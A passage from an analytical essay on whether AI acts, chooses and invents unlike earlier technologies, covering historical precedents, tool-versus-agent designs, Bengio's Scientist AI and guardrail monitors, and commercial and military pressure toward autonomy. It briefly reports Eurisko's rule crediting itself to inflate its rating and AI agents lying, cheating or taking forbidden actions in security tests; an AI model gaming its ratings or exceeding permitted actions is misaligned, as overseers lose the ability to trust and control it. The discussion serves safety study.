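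The reply about business incentives has another gap. Market pressure may discourage companies from using AI that fails, but it also encourages them to give more work to AI that succeeds. As systems become more reliable, businesses will have less reason to limit their power, and a single failure by a reliable system with too much power could still do great damage.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control, with regulation as a support. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan put more emphasis on politics. He said that a future in which AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems had good aims. He said that preventing it would be hard and that "we're going to need policy and we're going to need politics". This is a more convincing answer to the problem of competition,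 but it means that people can't expect to stay in control by default and will have to work for it politically.

### How the position has changed

The other important change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a critique by *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, predicted that this would begin within two to ten years and would produce models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

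In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. They said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. Two months later, they published a joint statement with *AI 2027* authors in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until what they call "strong AGI", which moved much of the dispute to what happens afterwards.

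In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan made the footnote part of the main claim, saying that the framework was correct and useful unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurred. He still doubted that self-improvement would have the consequences many people expect. The term could mean only that a model proposes many small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, which he called a glorified version of an old technique. Or it could mean that AI replaces the creativity of AI researchers worldwide.

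Narayanan also separated self-improvement from three other kinds of progress: humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of the four implies any of the others. An AI system that could redesign itself in a laboratory would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can last ten to fifteen years and involve thousands of patients, before it could cure a disease. These delays are a good reason to doubt that self-improvement would quickly transform medicine, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep control, because a system could attack a bank's computers without waiting for a trial.

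In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. But they now plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement regularly, using long, open-ended research tasks, to give early warning of its effects.

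They also want to remove some of the bottlenecks, for example by finding faster ways to test drugs. This creates a difficulty for their view, because they acknowledge that slowing change can buy time to shape a technology's effects, and some of the procedures that slow AI down also catch its mistakes. The laboratory will have to work out which delays people can safely remove and which help keep AI under control.

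## The view that earlier technologies already acted, chose and invented

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which doesn't initiate action, make choices or invent. Another argument for continuity is that AI systems do these things to some extent, but earlier machines did too. If this is right, Harari's contrast between AI and earlier technologies seems sharp mainly because he compares AI with the printing press and the bomb, which are among the most passive technologies.

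### The Morris worm and Knight Capital

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that runs by itself and copies itself from machine to machine, to show how poorly protected computers on the early internet were. *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford, 2003) describes how, on each computer it reached, the worm read the files that listed other connected computers and tried up to three ways of breaking into them. It also guessed passwords, first trying simple choices such as the user's own name, then a list of 432 words, and finally the dictionary. When a guess succeeded, it tried the same password on other computers where that user had an account.

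Morris released the worm on the evening of November 2 and gave it no further commands. By nine o'clock it had reached Stanford, on the other side of the country, and at its height it affected an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 computers, or 5 to 10 percent of the internet. He had meant it to stay unnoticed. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals ruling that upheld his conviction, the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. Morris feared that programmers would block it by faking a "yes", so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. That was far too often, and the copies piled up until computers crashed. He and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the message arrived too late because the network was clogged.

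On the three-grade scale, the worm gets a 1 rather than a 2 for initiation because Morris wrote all its goals into the program, including the intermediate goal of guessing passwords to reach other computers. The worm only filled in the names of users and machines. The invoice agent, by contrast, looked for a missing address without being instructed to.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost control of a program because of ordinary mistakes in maintaining and installing software. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American stock market regulator, Knight's servers still held an old routine for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges. A counter had originally stopped the routine once the customer's order was filled, but programmers moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the routine. In July 2012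 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had formerly switched on the old routine. On the eighth server the setting still did so, and when the market opened on August 1, that server kept sending orders even after customers' orders had been filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million. Its staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old routine there as well. Knight's system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

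Nobody asked for these trades, so in everyday language the program started them itself. It still gets only a 1, because it was repeating a fixed routine after the mechanism that should have stopped it had failed. The case is better evidence about power than about agency, since the program did enormous damage because it was fast, had direct access to the market and had no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. Disconnecting it would have ended the trading, but the SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to do that.

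### Watt's governor and the homing torpedo

Machines took over choices from people long before computers existed. From 1788, James Watt used a governor to keep his steam engines at a steady speed. The engine spun two heavy balls on hinged arms. When it ran too fast, the balls swung outward and moved a linkage that partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed, the balls dropped and the valve opened again. A worker at the valve would have had to judge how far to turn it. The governor scores 1 for choice because its proportions determined every adjustment in advance.

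Sienicki and Sienicki use the thermostat to distinguish responding from learning. The same distinction applies to a governor, which responded to every change in an engine's speed but controlled the engine no better after twenty years than when it was new.

In 1943 both sides in the Battle of the Atlantic introduced torpedoes that steered by sound. The American Mark 24, which aircraft dropped near a diving submarine, had four underwater microphones around its body and turned toward the loudest noise. Germany's T5, which submarines fired at the warships escorting convoys, homed in on propeller noise. German crews had orders to dive deep and keep quiet after firing it, because it could also home in on their own submarine.

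These torpedoes challenge Harari's claim that people chose weapons' targets before AI. A captain who fired a T5 toward several escorts chose to attack, but he did not choose which ship it would hit. The torpedo still gets a 1 because it picked the ship by applying a fixed rule to the sounds it detected. The Allies could exploit that rule by towing noisemakers behind their ships for the torpedoes to chase. A language model would be harder to exploit this way because nobody wrote down the rule behind its choices, though people do find tricks that work on language models too.

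### The antenna for NASA's ST5 mission

In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small satellites, with an antenna that no engineer had drawn. The antenna, a single wire with a series of odd bends, was the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Linden, Hornby and colleagues produced it with an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection.

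Each candidate design was a short recipe made of two kinds of instruction: add a piece of wire of a certain length, or turn by a certain angle. The program built the antenna from the recipe inside a simulator and calculated how well it would work. It kept the better recipes, varied them to produce a new generation, and repeated the process. In the first version of the search, the score was the product of three penalties, and the program looked for the lowest score:

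*score = reflection × gain error × weak spots*

The reflection penalty was for signal that bounced back instead of leaving the antenna. Gain error measured how far signal strength was from its target in the required directions, and weak spots counted the directions in which the signal was below the minimum. The program multiplied the penalties, so halving any one of them halved the score, and the search could improve a design by reducing whichever penalty was easiest to reduce.

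Each satellite carried two antennas. In tests on a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 percent efficiency, compared with 38 percent for a pair that a contractor had designed by conventional methods. The evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one.

Then NASA changed the orbit, so the antenna had to send a usable signal straight up as well as to the sides. The first evolved design had four identical arms, and this symmetry prevented it from sending any signal straight up. The engineers saw that no amount of searching would fix this. They changed the recipe to a single arm without branches, rewrote the score, and had a new antenna within a month.

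The search gets a 1 for invention because people had defined the space of possible designs. It found a shape they probably would not have thought of, but it had no way to detect if that was the wrong space to search. AlphaEvolve later used the same kind of search.

### Eurisko

The strongest precedent is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford. It searched for both new designs and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search (Lenat 1983, *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*).

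In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko in a national tournament for a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. He gave it the rules and a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet at random and simulated battles between the versions. After each battle it compared the two fleets and drafted several rules, any of which would have correctly predicted the winner. It checked these against earlier battles, and if more than one fit, it built new fleets to decide between them. It then used the remaining rules to guide further changes. The most general rule was to choose values that were nearly, but not quite, as extreme as the game allowed.

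Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with dozens of small weapons each. In a typical battle it lost about fifteen ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed only five of the enemy's twenty, but by the fifth exchange the enemy had none left. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with it had ever played the game. It won again in 1982, after the organizers changed the rules.

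Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent. He let it run overnight and went through its ideas each morning, throwing out bad rules and rewarding good ones. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982) that one morning he noticed a fleet had lost everything except a tiny lifeboat that no weapon could hit. Eurisko had undervalued the lifeboat, so Lenat made sure that the tournament fleet included one. The program also designed a component for three-dimensional chips that performed two logical operations at once, and Gibbons built it in his laboratory.

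Eurisko deserves a 2 for invention because it found new methods as well as new designs. It also set intermediate goals. Its rules proposed tasks, such as finding an example of a concept or generalizing a successful rule, and it worked through them in an order that depended on its own ratings.

Eurisko's choices were sometimes hard to understand, too. One of the first rules it wrote quickly rose to nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat could not see why at first. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery. This comes close to passing Good's test for whether a machine has made a judgment.

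| Technology | Initiation | Choice | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's governor (1788) | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | None |
| Homing torpedo (1943) | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | None |
| Eurisko (1981–82) | Grade 2, inside its own computer | Grade 2 | Grade 2, with Lenat's help |
| Morris worm (1988) | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | None |
| ST5 antenna search (2006) | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | Grade 1 |
| Knight Capital's router (2012) | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | None |

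On a generous reading, a single program reached grade 2 on all three properties more than forty years ago. The case for calling AI the first technology of this kind therefore depends on its reaching that grade across many fields.

### Ellul, Winner and Arthur on technology as a whole

Some theorists argue that technology can escape human direction even if no machine has aims. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made this argument in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt for its efficiency, from assembly lines to advertising. Once someone finds a measurably more efficient method, he argued, people no longer really choose whether to adopt it, because factories and states that refuse it lose to their rivals. Each method also creates problems that require further methods, and although people carry out every step, none of them decides where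 the process is going.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, examined this idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and focused more on how large systems change what people want. He called this "reverse adaptation", meaning that people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, an electricity company might build power stations to meet demand, then encourage people to use more electricity to recover the cost of the stations.

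Ellul's version is too strong, because people do sometimes reject efficient technologies. Governments phased out cheap, effective chemicals because they were destroying the ozone layer. Winner's version is more plausible, and it supports Harari's worry about dependence on AI. But it applies equally to railways, so it doesn't show whether AI is different. Such a drift also continues only while enormous numbers of people cooperate with it. An AI system that could act by itself might need much less cooperation.

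In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur similarly argues that new technologies are combinations of existing ones, so that technology in a sense builds itself out of its own parts, with human inventors doing the assembly. He and Wolfgang Polak had tried this idea in 2006 with a program that wired simple logic circuits together at random. When a circuit met one of the needs on a list, the program kept it and used it as a part in later circuits. The program eventually produced circuits that added eight-digit binary numbers, but only because the list also included simpler needs that served as intermediate steps. Arthur and Polak wrote the list, so this is grade 1 invention, like the antenna.

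### Corporations as agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a precedent from human institutions rather than machines. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that corporations, courts and states can be agents in their own right, because they form judgments about the world, have aims and act on them. They use a puzzle about voting to answer the obvious objection that "the company decided" is just shorthand for what its members decided.

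Suppose a company has three directors and will open a factory only if demand will last and the company can afford it.

| | Will demand last? | Can we afford it? | Open the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. A company that wants to give coherent reasons for its actions needs a procedure to deal with this. If it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from the results, it will judge that it should open the factory, and open it, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

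If corporations are agents, people have lived with powerful non-human agents for centuries. Corporations start projects that nobody outside them asked for, choose between aims, and run laboratories that invent things. Societies have developed ways to govern them, including licenses, audits and liability rules. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that corporate and AI agents raise similar questions about responsibility.

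The comparison with corporations is useful but only partly reassuring. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India before the British government took over in 1858, eighty-five years after Parliament first passed a law to regulate it. Corporations also consist of people, so a clerk can refuse an order or report it to the police, and a court can send a director to prison. An AI system that carried out its own decisions would not depend on employees to do so, and some of these checks would be missing.

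### Is a new combination a difference in kind?

Sienicki and Sienicki take a position between Harari's and the argument for continuity. They hold that earlier systems could already learn, plan, act, operate at scale and contribute to design. In their view, general-purpose AI adds a way to connect learned abilities to actions in the outside world across a broad range of tasks. A system can retrieve information to support a plan, store earlier results in memory, and carry out the next step through software.

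The precedents look much weaker outside the tasks they were designed for. The governor would have kept feeding steam to an engine that was breaking apart, as long as its speed was right. The torpedo could not distinguish a ship from a noisemaker. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but the router could not access that record or detect this any other way. When Linden and colleagues moved on to an antenna for a communications satellite, they had to choose a different type of antenna and write a new way of describing it before the search could begin.

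The Morris worm could infect only two kinds of computer. At the University of Pennsylvania, where it found no vulnerable machines, it made 210 attempts over twelve hours without coming up with anything new. Spafford notes that one of its break-in methods failed on one of the two kinds because Morris had not included the right code, which a programmer could have written in a few hours. Administrators at Purdue found they could keep the worm out by creating a folder with a particular name.

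Eurisko is the hardest case because Lenat applied it to eight fields, but much of this breadth came from him. He added 146 concepts by hand before it could design a fleet, and he relied on Gibbons's expertise for chips. In elementary mathematics, Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. Its attempts to change the code that controlled its own search always produced bugs. Lenat also recognized that such a program could not go beyond what was in its simulator, so one given a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's. Eurisko's predecessor, a mathematics program called AM, had raised similar hopes, but Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

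A general-purpose model needs far less of this preparation than Eurisko did. The small firm's manager could ask the model behind her invoice agent to translate a contract or find a fault in her website without first typing in 146 concepts. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that some uses still require more training or considerable engineering, and that a model may succeed at a task that is new to the user only because its training data contained something similar.

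Whether general-purpose AI differs in kind from earlier technologies depends on the standard. If Arthur is right that every technology is a combination of older ones, being a new combination does not set AI apart. But he calls a technology radically new only if it achieves its purpose by a new principle, as the jet engine did when it replaced the piston engine and propeller. General-purpose AI meets that standard, because one broadly trained model can replace many programs that people would once have written separately. Meeting it does not make a technology an independent actor, however, since the jet engine also met it and was not one.

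A better standard for questions of safety is whether the old ways of stopping a machine still work. The folder at Purdue stopped the worm because the worm could not look for another way in. A program that could spread like the worm and also had a general ability to find new methods could have searched for one, and the administrators would have needed a different kind of defense. By this standard, a combination of old parts can differ in kind from earlier machines. The combination can also help defenders, because each component, such as the memory or the permissions, is another place where people can limit or interrupt the system.

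The combination does not turn grade 2 into grade 3. Eurisko's self-crediting rule found an unexpected way to score well on a rating that Lenat set up, but it did not give the program a new final goal. A system that works across every field could go much further than Eurisko did and still be pursuing, even if badly, an aim that people gave it.

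## The view that AI can be built to invent without acting

If general-purpose AI combines parts that engineers once built separately, they can also leave some of those parts out. Writers who take this position accept that a machine able to start actions, make choices and invent would be something new, but they don't think anyone has to build one. People mostly want AI for its inventions, such as new drugs and better batteries, and they could have these while deciding what to do with them. AlphaFold already works this way for proteins. Keeping a system that passive is harder when it can work in every field.

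### Tools, services and a limit on combinations

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his model for a safe AGI. It plans routes far better than most people can, but it doesn't drive the car. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) describes a tool and an agent as programs that share a first step, in which they calculate from their data which action would do most to increase some quantity. The tool then displays that action, with its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, they can choose to write only the first step.

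This stops the system from initiating action and leaves the final choice with the user, although the system still decides which options to list first. Any inventing happens in the first step, which is unchanged. The small firm's manager had a tool of this kind when she used only a language model. The controller that turned it into an agent was separate software, so Karnofsky's two steps can still be separated today. But he also thought AGI should run as a tool by default, since practically all software did, and companies have since put enormous effort into the second step.

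*Tools want to become agents* objects that when someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the answer may be to put the AI in charge, because the AI is often the most capable resource available. If the manager asked how to get her invoices paid, an honest answer would be to connect the model to her mail account. She could refuse, but a user who keeps following good advice may end up turning the tool into an agent.

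Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to a whole economy in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described "comprehensive AI services", in which general ability comes from many systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or testing a circuit, and then stop. Some services develop new ones, so AI can improve without any single machine improving itself. In this model, no unified agent pursues final goals for years, and people and organizations decide what the services are for.

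Drexler doesn't deny that people will build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a passage in which he says the importance of concerns about them is "assumed, not debated". A weak point in his model is how the services are connected. One service could search the firm's invoices, another could draft emails and a third could send them. They remain separate services if a person or a fixed script connects them, but if a planning service decides which to call next, the collection is the invoice agent again, however narrow its parts are.

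Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) starts from a different set of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He objects to systems that have all three to a high degree. AlphaFold has intelligence without the other two, and a self-driving car has autonomy without generality. He would use limits on computing power and stricter legal liability to discourage companies from combining all three. An AI that invented in every field would already have generality and intelligence, so under his proposal it would have to be passive.

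Autonomy is the easiest of Aguirre's three properties to add later, because a programmer can put a controller around a passive model in an afternoon. Narrowness is much harder to remove, since connecting AlphaFold to a bank's computers, for example, would not make it able to do banking.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) propose a more permissive rule in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They use a three-level scale in which a system achieves set objectives, adapts to changes around it, or develops its own objectives. They oppose only the third level without responsible human oversight. This rule would allow the invoice agent, because it forbids grade 3 initiation but does not separate inventing from acting.

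### How a Scientist AI would work

An AI system that isn't connected to anything else could still have aims and pursue them through its answers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks current training methods make this likely. Developers train models to imitate people, who have aims, and then reward the models for answers that users like. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that learns to explain the world instead of imitating people or pleasing users.

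They argue that dangerous agency requires three things: intelligence, means of acting ("affordances") and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. They would eliminate goal-directedness and greatly reduce the means of acting, so that one protection remains if the other fails.

The system has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight. The weight depends on how well the theory fits and how short it is. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

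*probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (weight of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)*

Suppose chemists ask whether a new electrolyte, the substance that carries charge inside a battery, will survive 1,000 charges. Theory A, with a weight of 0.75, gives an 80 percent chance, and theory B, with a weight of 0.25, gives a 20 percent chance. The weighted average is 65 percent (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). A system that used only the theory with the most weight would answer 80 percent. It would also miss a fire risk that only theory B predicted, which the average would include. In practice nobody can list every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly from examples that the world model generates.

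Each question has one correct probability, which is meant to prevent the system from choosing an answer for its effects. This is harder to ensure when the prediction itself influences events. If a trusted system announced that a bank would probably fail, depositors might withdraw their money and make it fail. If it announced that the bank was safe, they might leave their money there and the bank might survive. Both answers would be accurate, so a system free to pick between them would be choosing what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

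A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the design a formal safety argument and adds two requirements for training. First, the data must distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". The system then treats a threat in a novel as something an author wrote, which it has to explain rather than imitate. Second, training must never reward the system for what happens after people receive its answers, a requirement the paper calls "consequence invariance". Developers can't even choose between two versions of the system based on which worked out better in use.

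Serious deliberate harm, it argues, would require a predictor to understate danger across many questions in a coordinated way. Very few of the possible predictors at any given level of training error would do this, and nothing in training pushes towards them. The paper's bound is a product of two numbers:

*chance of training a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of error, and C is the factor by which training could accidentally multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think that both numbers are small, but the theorem doesn't prove it. They also specify what sorting the data must achieve, but don't give a finished method for doing it.

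The same system could serve as a guardrail that checks other AI. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates how much the action would raise the chance of harm, and blocks it if the increase is above a limit. If a safety rule is ambiguous, the guardrail considers every plausible reading. For example, if the invoice agent proposed to threaten all nine customers with legal action, the guardrail could estimate the chance that this breaks the manager's rule about treating customers fairly. In the 2025 plan, the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so it can't be a small, cheap add-on.

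Inventing requires proposing new ideas as well as judging them. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, describes on its research page a "generator" that proposes ideas and a neutral "estimator" that assesses them. According to the 2026 paper, any agency needed for creative thought belongs in separate code that people can inspect. This concedes that inventing may take some agency, and confining that agency to inspectable code is a more modest aim than removing it.

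People could also deliberately undo the separation by repeatedly asking a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and feeding the results into the next question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers, and in the 2025 plan they call for laws and treaties as well as technical safeguards.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany had provided C$300 million by September 2026. The chip maker NVIDIA has donated computing resources to train and test parts of the system at scale.

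Most of the published results so far are arguments and studies of existing models. In one experiment, LawZero's researchers disturbed the internal activity of open models at a chosen sentence, then asked the models to identify the sentence, which they often did with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model that can detect such disturbances might be able to detect that it is in training, but the experiment did not produce a component of a Scientist AI.

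LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. Its 2025 plan was to build the first guardrails by adapting existing language models and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. An adapted model would still have learned by imitating people, so its success would be weak evidence that the full design works. LawZero also says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is researching agentic extensions, so even the leading developer of non-agentic AI expects people to want systems that act.

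### Branwen's case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen predicted this demand in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which argues that agents will beat tools in the market and also learn better.

Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one step can speed up a whole process. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, perfecting the software can at most double the system's speed unless the supervisor is removed. As the software improves, the human step takes up a larger share of the total time, so removing it brings a larger gain. Branwen adds that advice is only a substitute for what people want, since a driver who asks for directions would prefer to reach the destination without having to drive.

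Branwen's more original argument is that choosing what to compute, read or try is itself a kind of action, and that systems able to make these choices learn more from less data. A program that learns to recognize animals from 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat would benefit from requesting more photos of cats. A robot arm moving at random would almost never grip anything, so a recording of its movements would contain few or no successes to learn from. To learn to grip, the arm has to try a movement, keep what nearly worked and try again.

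The advantage can be very large. Suppose an electrolyte breaks down at some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and chemists want to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree. If they test at every tenth of a degree, they need about a thousand tests. If they test first at 50 degrees, then at 25 or 75 depending on the result, and so on, they need ten, because each test halves the remaining range.

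Branwen is right about this, but most of the choices on his list happen inside a computer, such as which part of a sentence a network gives the most weight, how long it computes and which examples it trains on next. None of these choices lets a system send an email. A fixed rule, such as the halving rule, can make some of them, and that is only grade 1 on the scale for choice. Large language models also learned an enormous amount from fixed collections of text without choosing any of it. This counts against the argument about learning, though Branwen draws a different lesson. He says he found the danger of tools mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate agents.

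Both sides cite the Go program AlphaGo as evidence. For Branwen, it shows that acting works better than watching, since the program became superhuman only after it stopped copying human games and played against itself. For Bengio and colleagues, it shows the value of a good world model. The rules of Go fit on a page, so a computer can generate as many practice games as it needs. Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference between them is whether a simulation can replace the real world, as it can in Go but often can't in chemistry, where someone then has to run an experiment.

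### Commercial and military pressure

Events since 2025 fit Branwen's economic prediction well. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could fill in forms and place orders in a web browser, and a month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs software. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. Companies did not go back to building tools after the serious incidents that Bengio examined in September 2026 in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

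*Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) says that the main program in Silicon Valley is almost entirely about automating human work, but that nothing in the technology requires this. Unger and Narayanan report that a small but growing number of businesses have become interested in collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. They want agents that reveal their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that people can intervene. Programmers can already do this because coding agents write source code that a person can read and change. If the agents produced only finished programs, programmers could only accept or reject them. Making an agent's work visible in this way would give people more control over it, but the agent would still not be a tool.

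Armed forces have a further reason to want autonomy, because waiting for a human decision may make them slower than an enemy. Branwen's essay describes the United States Air Force struggling to find enough drone pilots, and operational pressure slowly reducing the remaining human control to routine approval. Adewumi and colleagues note that a weapon without objectives of its own would still be extremely dangerous if it adapted to its surroundings without responsible oversight.

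The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a supplier could limit such uses. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September 2026, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

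The refusal shows only that the Pentagon would not let a supplier rule out Claude firing weapons, not that it intended to let Claude do so. The appeals court's reasoning is more troubling for anyone who hopes to keep AI passive. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, yet a developer would need that ability to enforce limits after delivery. A limit built into the design before delivery might avoid that objection, but a customer who wanted autonomy could buy a different model. Aguirre's proposal would at least address this problem by binding every supplier.

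### Searching for a new battery material

Supporters of this view also have to show that a system that only answers questions can invent. This is relatively easy for a proof or a piece of software, because a computer can often check whether it works. But a battery material has to survive in a real battery, and until someone tests it there, the system has only proposed an invention.

A Scientist AI could still choose the tests. Bengio and colleagues propose that it recommend experiments by information gain, the amount by which a result is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. In the electrolyte example, where theory A has a weight of 0.75 and theory B 0.25, the uncertainty is 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The 1,000-charge test would reduce this by only 0.21 bits on average, because either theory could be true whatever the result. Suppose a chemical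 analysis would find a certain by-product 95 percent of the time if A is true and 5 percent of the time if B is. That test would reduce the uncertainty by 0.56 bits on average, and it might take an hour instead of a year. The system can calculate these figures without running any experiments, and people then run the analysis.

The system loses quick feedback. Under the 2026 design, the consequences of its predictions can enter its training data only in a later training run. Chemists could put new results into their next question, but according to the 2025 plan, a system that repeatedly receives its own outputs and new observations is becoming an agent. The designers therefore want people to be involved between one question and the next, which slows the feedback.

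How much this costs depends on the work. Suppose each test of the breakdown temperature takes a day, a robotic laboratory can run ten tests side by side, and chemists meet once a week to approve tests. The search could then go in three ways:

| Who orders the tests | Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system, one test at a time | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 days |
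| Chemists, one test at a time | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 weeks |
| Chemists, in batches run side by side | 10 | 3 | 30 | 3 weeks |

Batches recover most of the lost time because ten evenly spaced tests divide the remaining range into eleven parts, and three rounds divide it into 1,331. The chemists have to run twenty extra tests. The AI system could use batches too and finish in three days, but for many materials it is reasonable for the chemists to wait three weeks to keep the decision.

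The advantage of autonomy nearly disappears when tests are slower. A battery that a machine charges twice a day needs 500 days to reach 1,000 charges. If a chemist takes a day to approve the test, the project takes 0.2 percent longer. Branwen uses Amdahl's law to argue against human supervisors, but by the same law, removing the chemist's approval would save little time here, because the battery is the slow step.

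Investors are nevertheless funding laboratories run by AI. *Periodic Labs raises $300M for AI robotic labs* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a company founded by former Google and OpenAI researchers to automate scientific discovery, starting with superconductors. A system allowed to order tests could follow up a surprising result overnight, but it could also mix something flammable, use up the budget or interfere with the instruments that measure its success.

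A workable middle course is to let the system act within fixed limits. Karnofsky allowed a tool a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data, with more freedom as people gained experience with it. A battery laboratory could give its system a list of permitted chemicals, a maximum temperature and a weekly budget, and let it order any test within those limits while a guardrail checks each one. Such a system would initiate action at grade 2, since it would set its own intermediate goals, but only within the laboratory. This approach abandons the claim that AI can invent without acting at all, but it still supports the more useful claim that an AI's actions can be much more limited than its thinking.

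The compromise works for batteries because the experiments are physical and take place in an enclosed room. It is much harder to apply to software and computer security, where a test takes seconds, human approval would take up most of the time, and the test environment may be connected to the internet.

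## Do AI systems start actions nobody asked for?

AI agents connected to the internet have done things that their operators did not ask for and would have forbidden. The clearest cases come from computer security tests, in which researchers give an agent a target and tools and leave it to work. How much initiative the agents showed depends on who set each goal and on what triggers an agent to act without a new request.

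### How agents act without a fresh request

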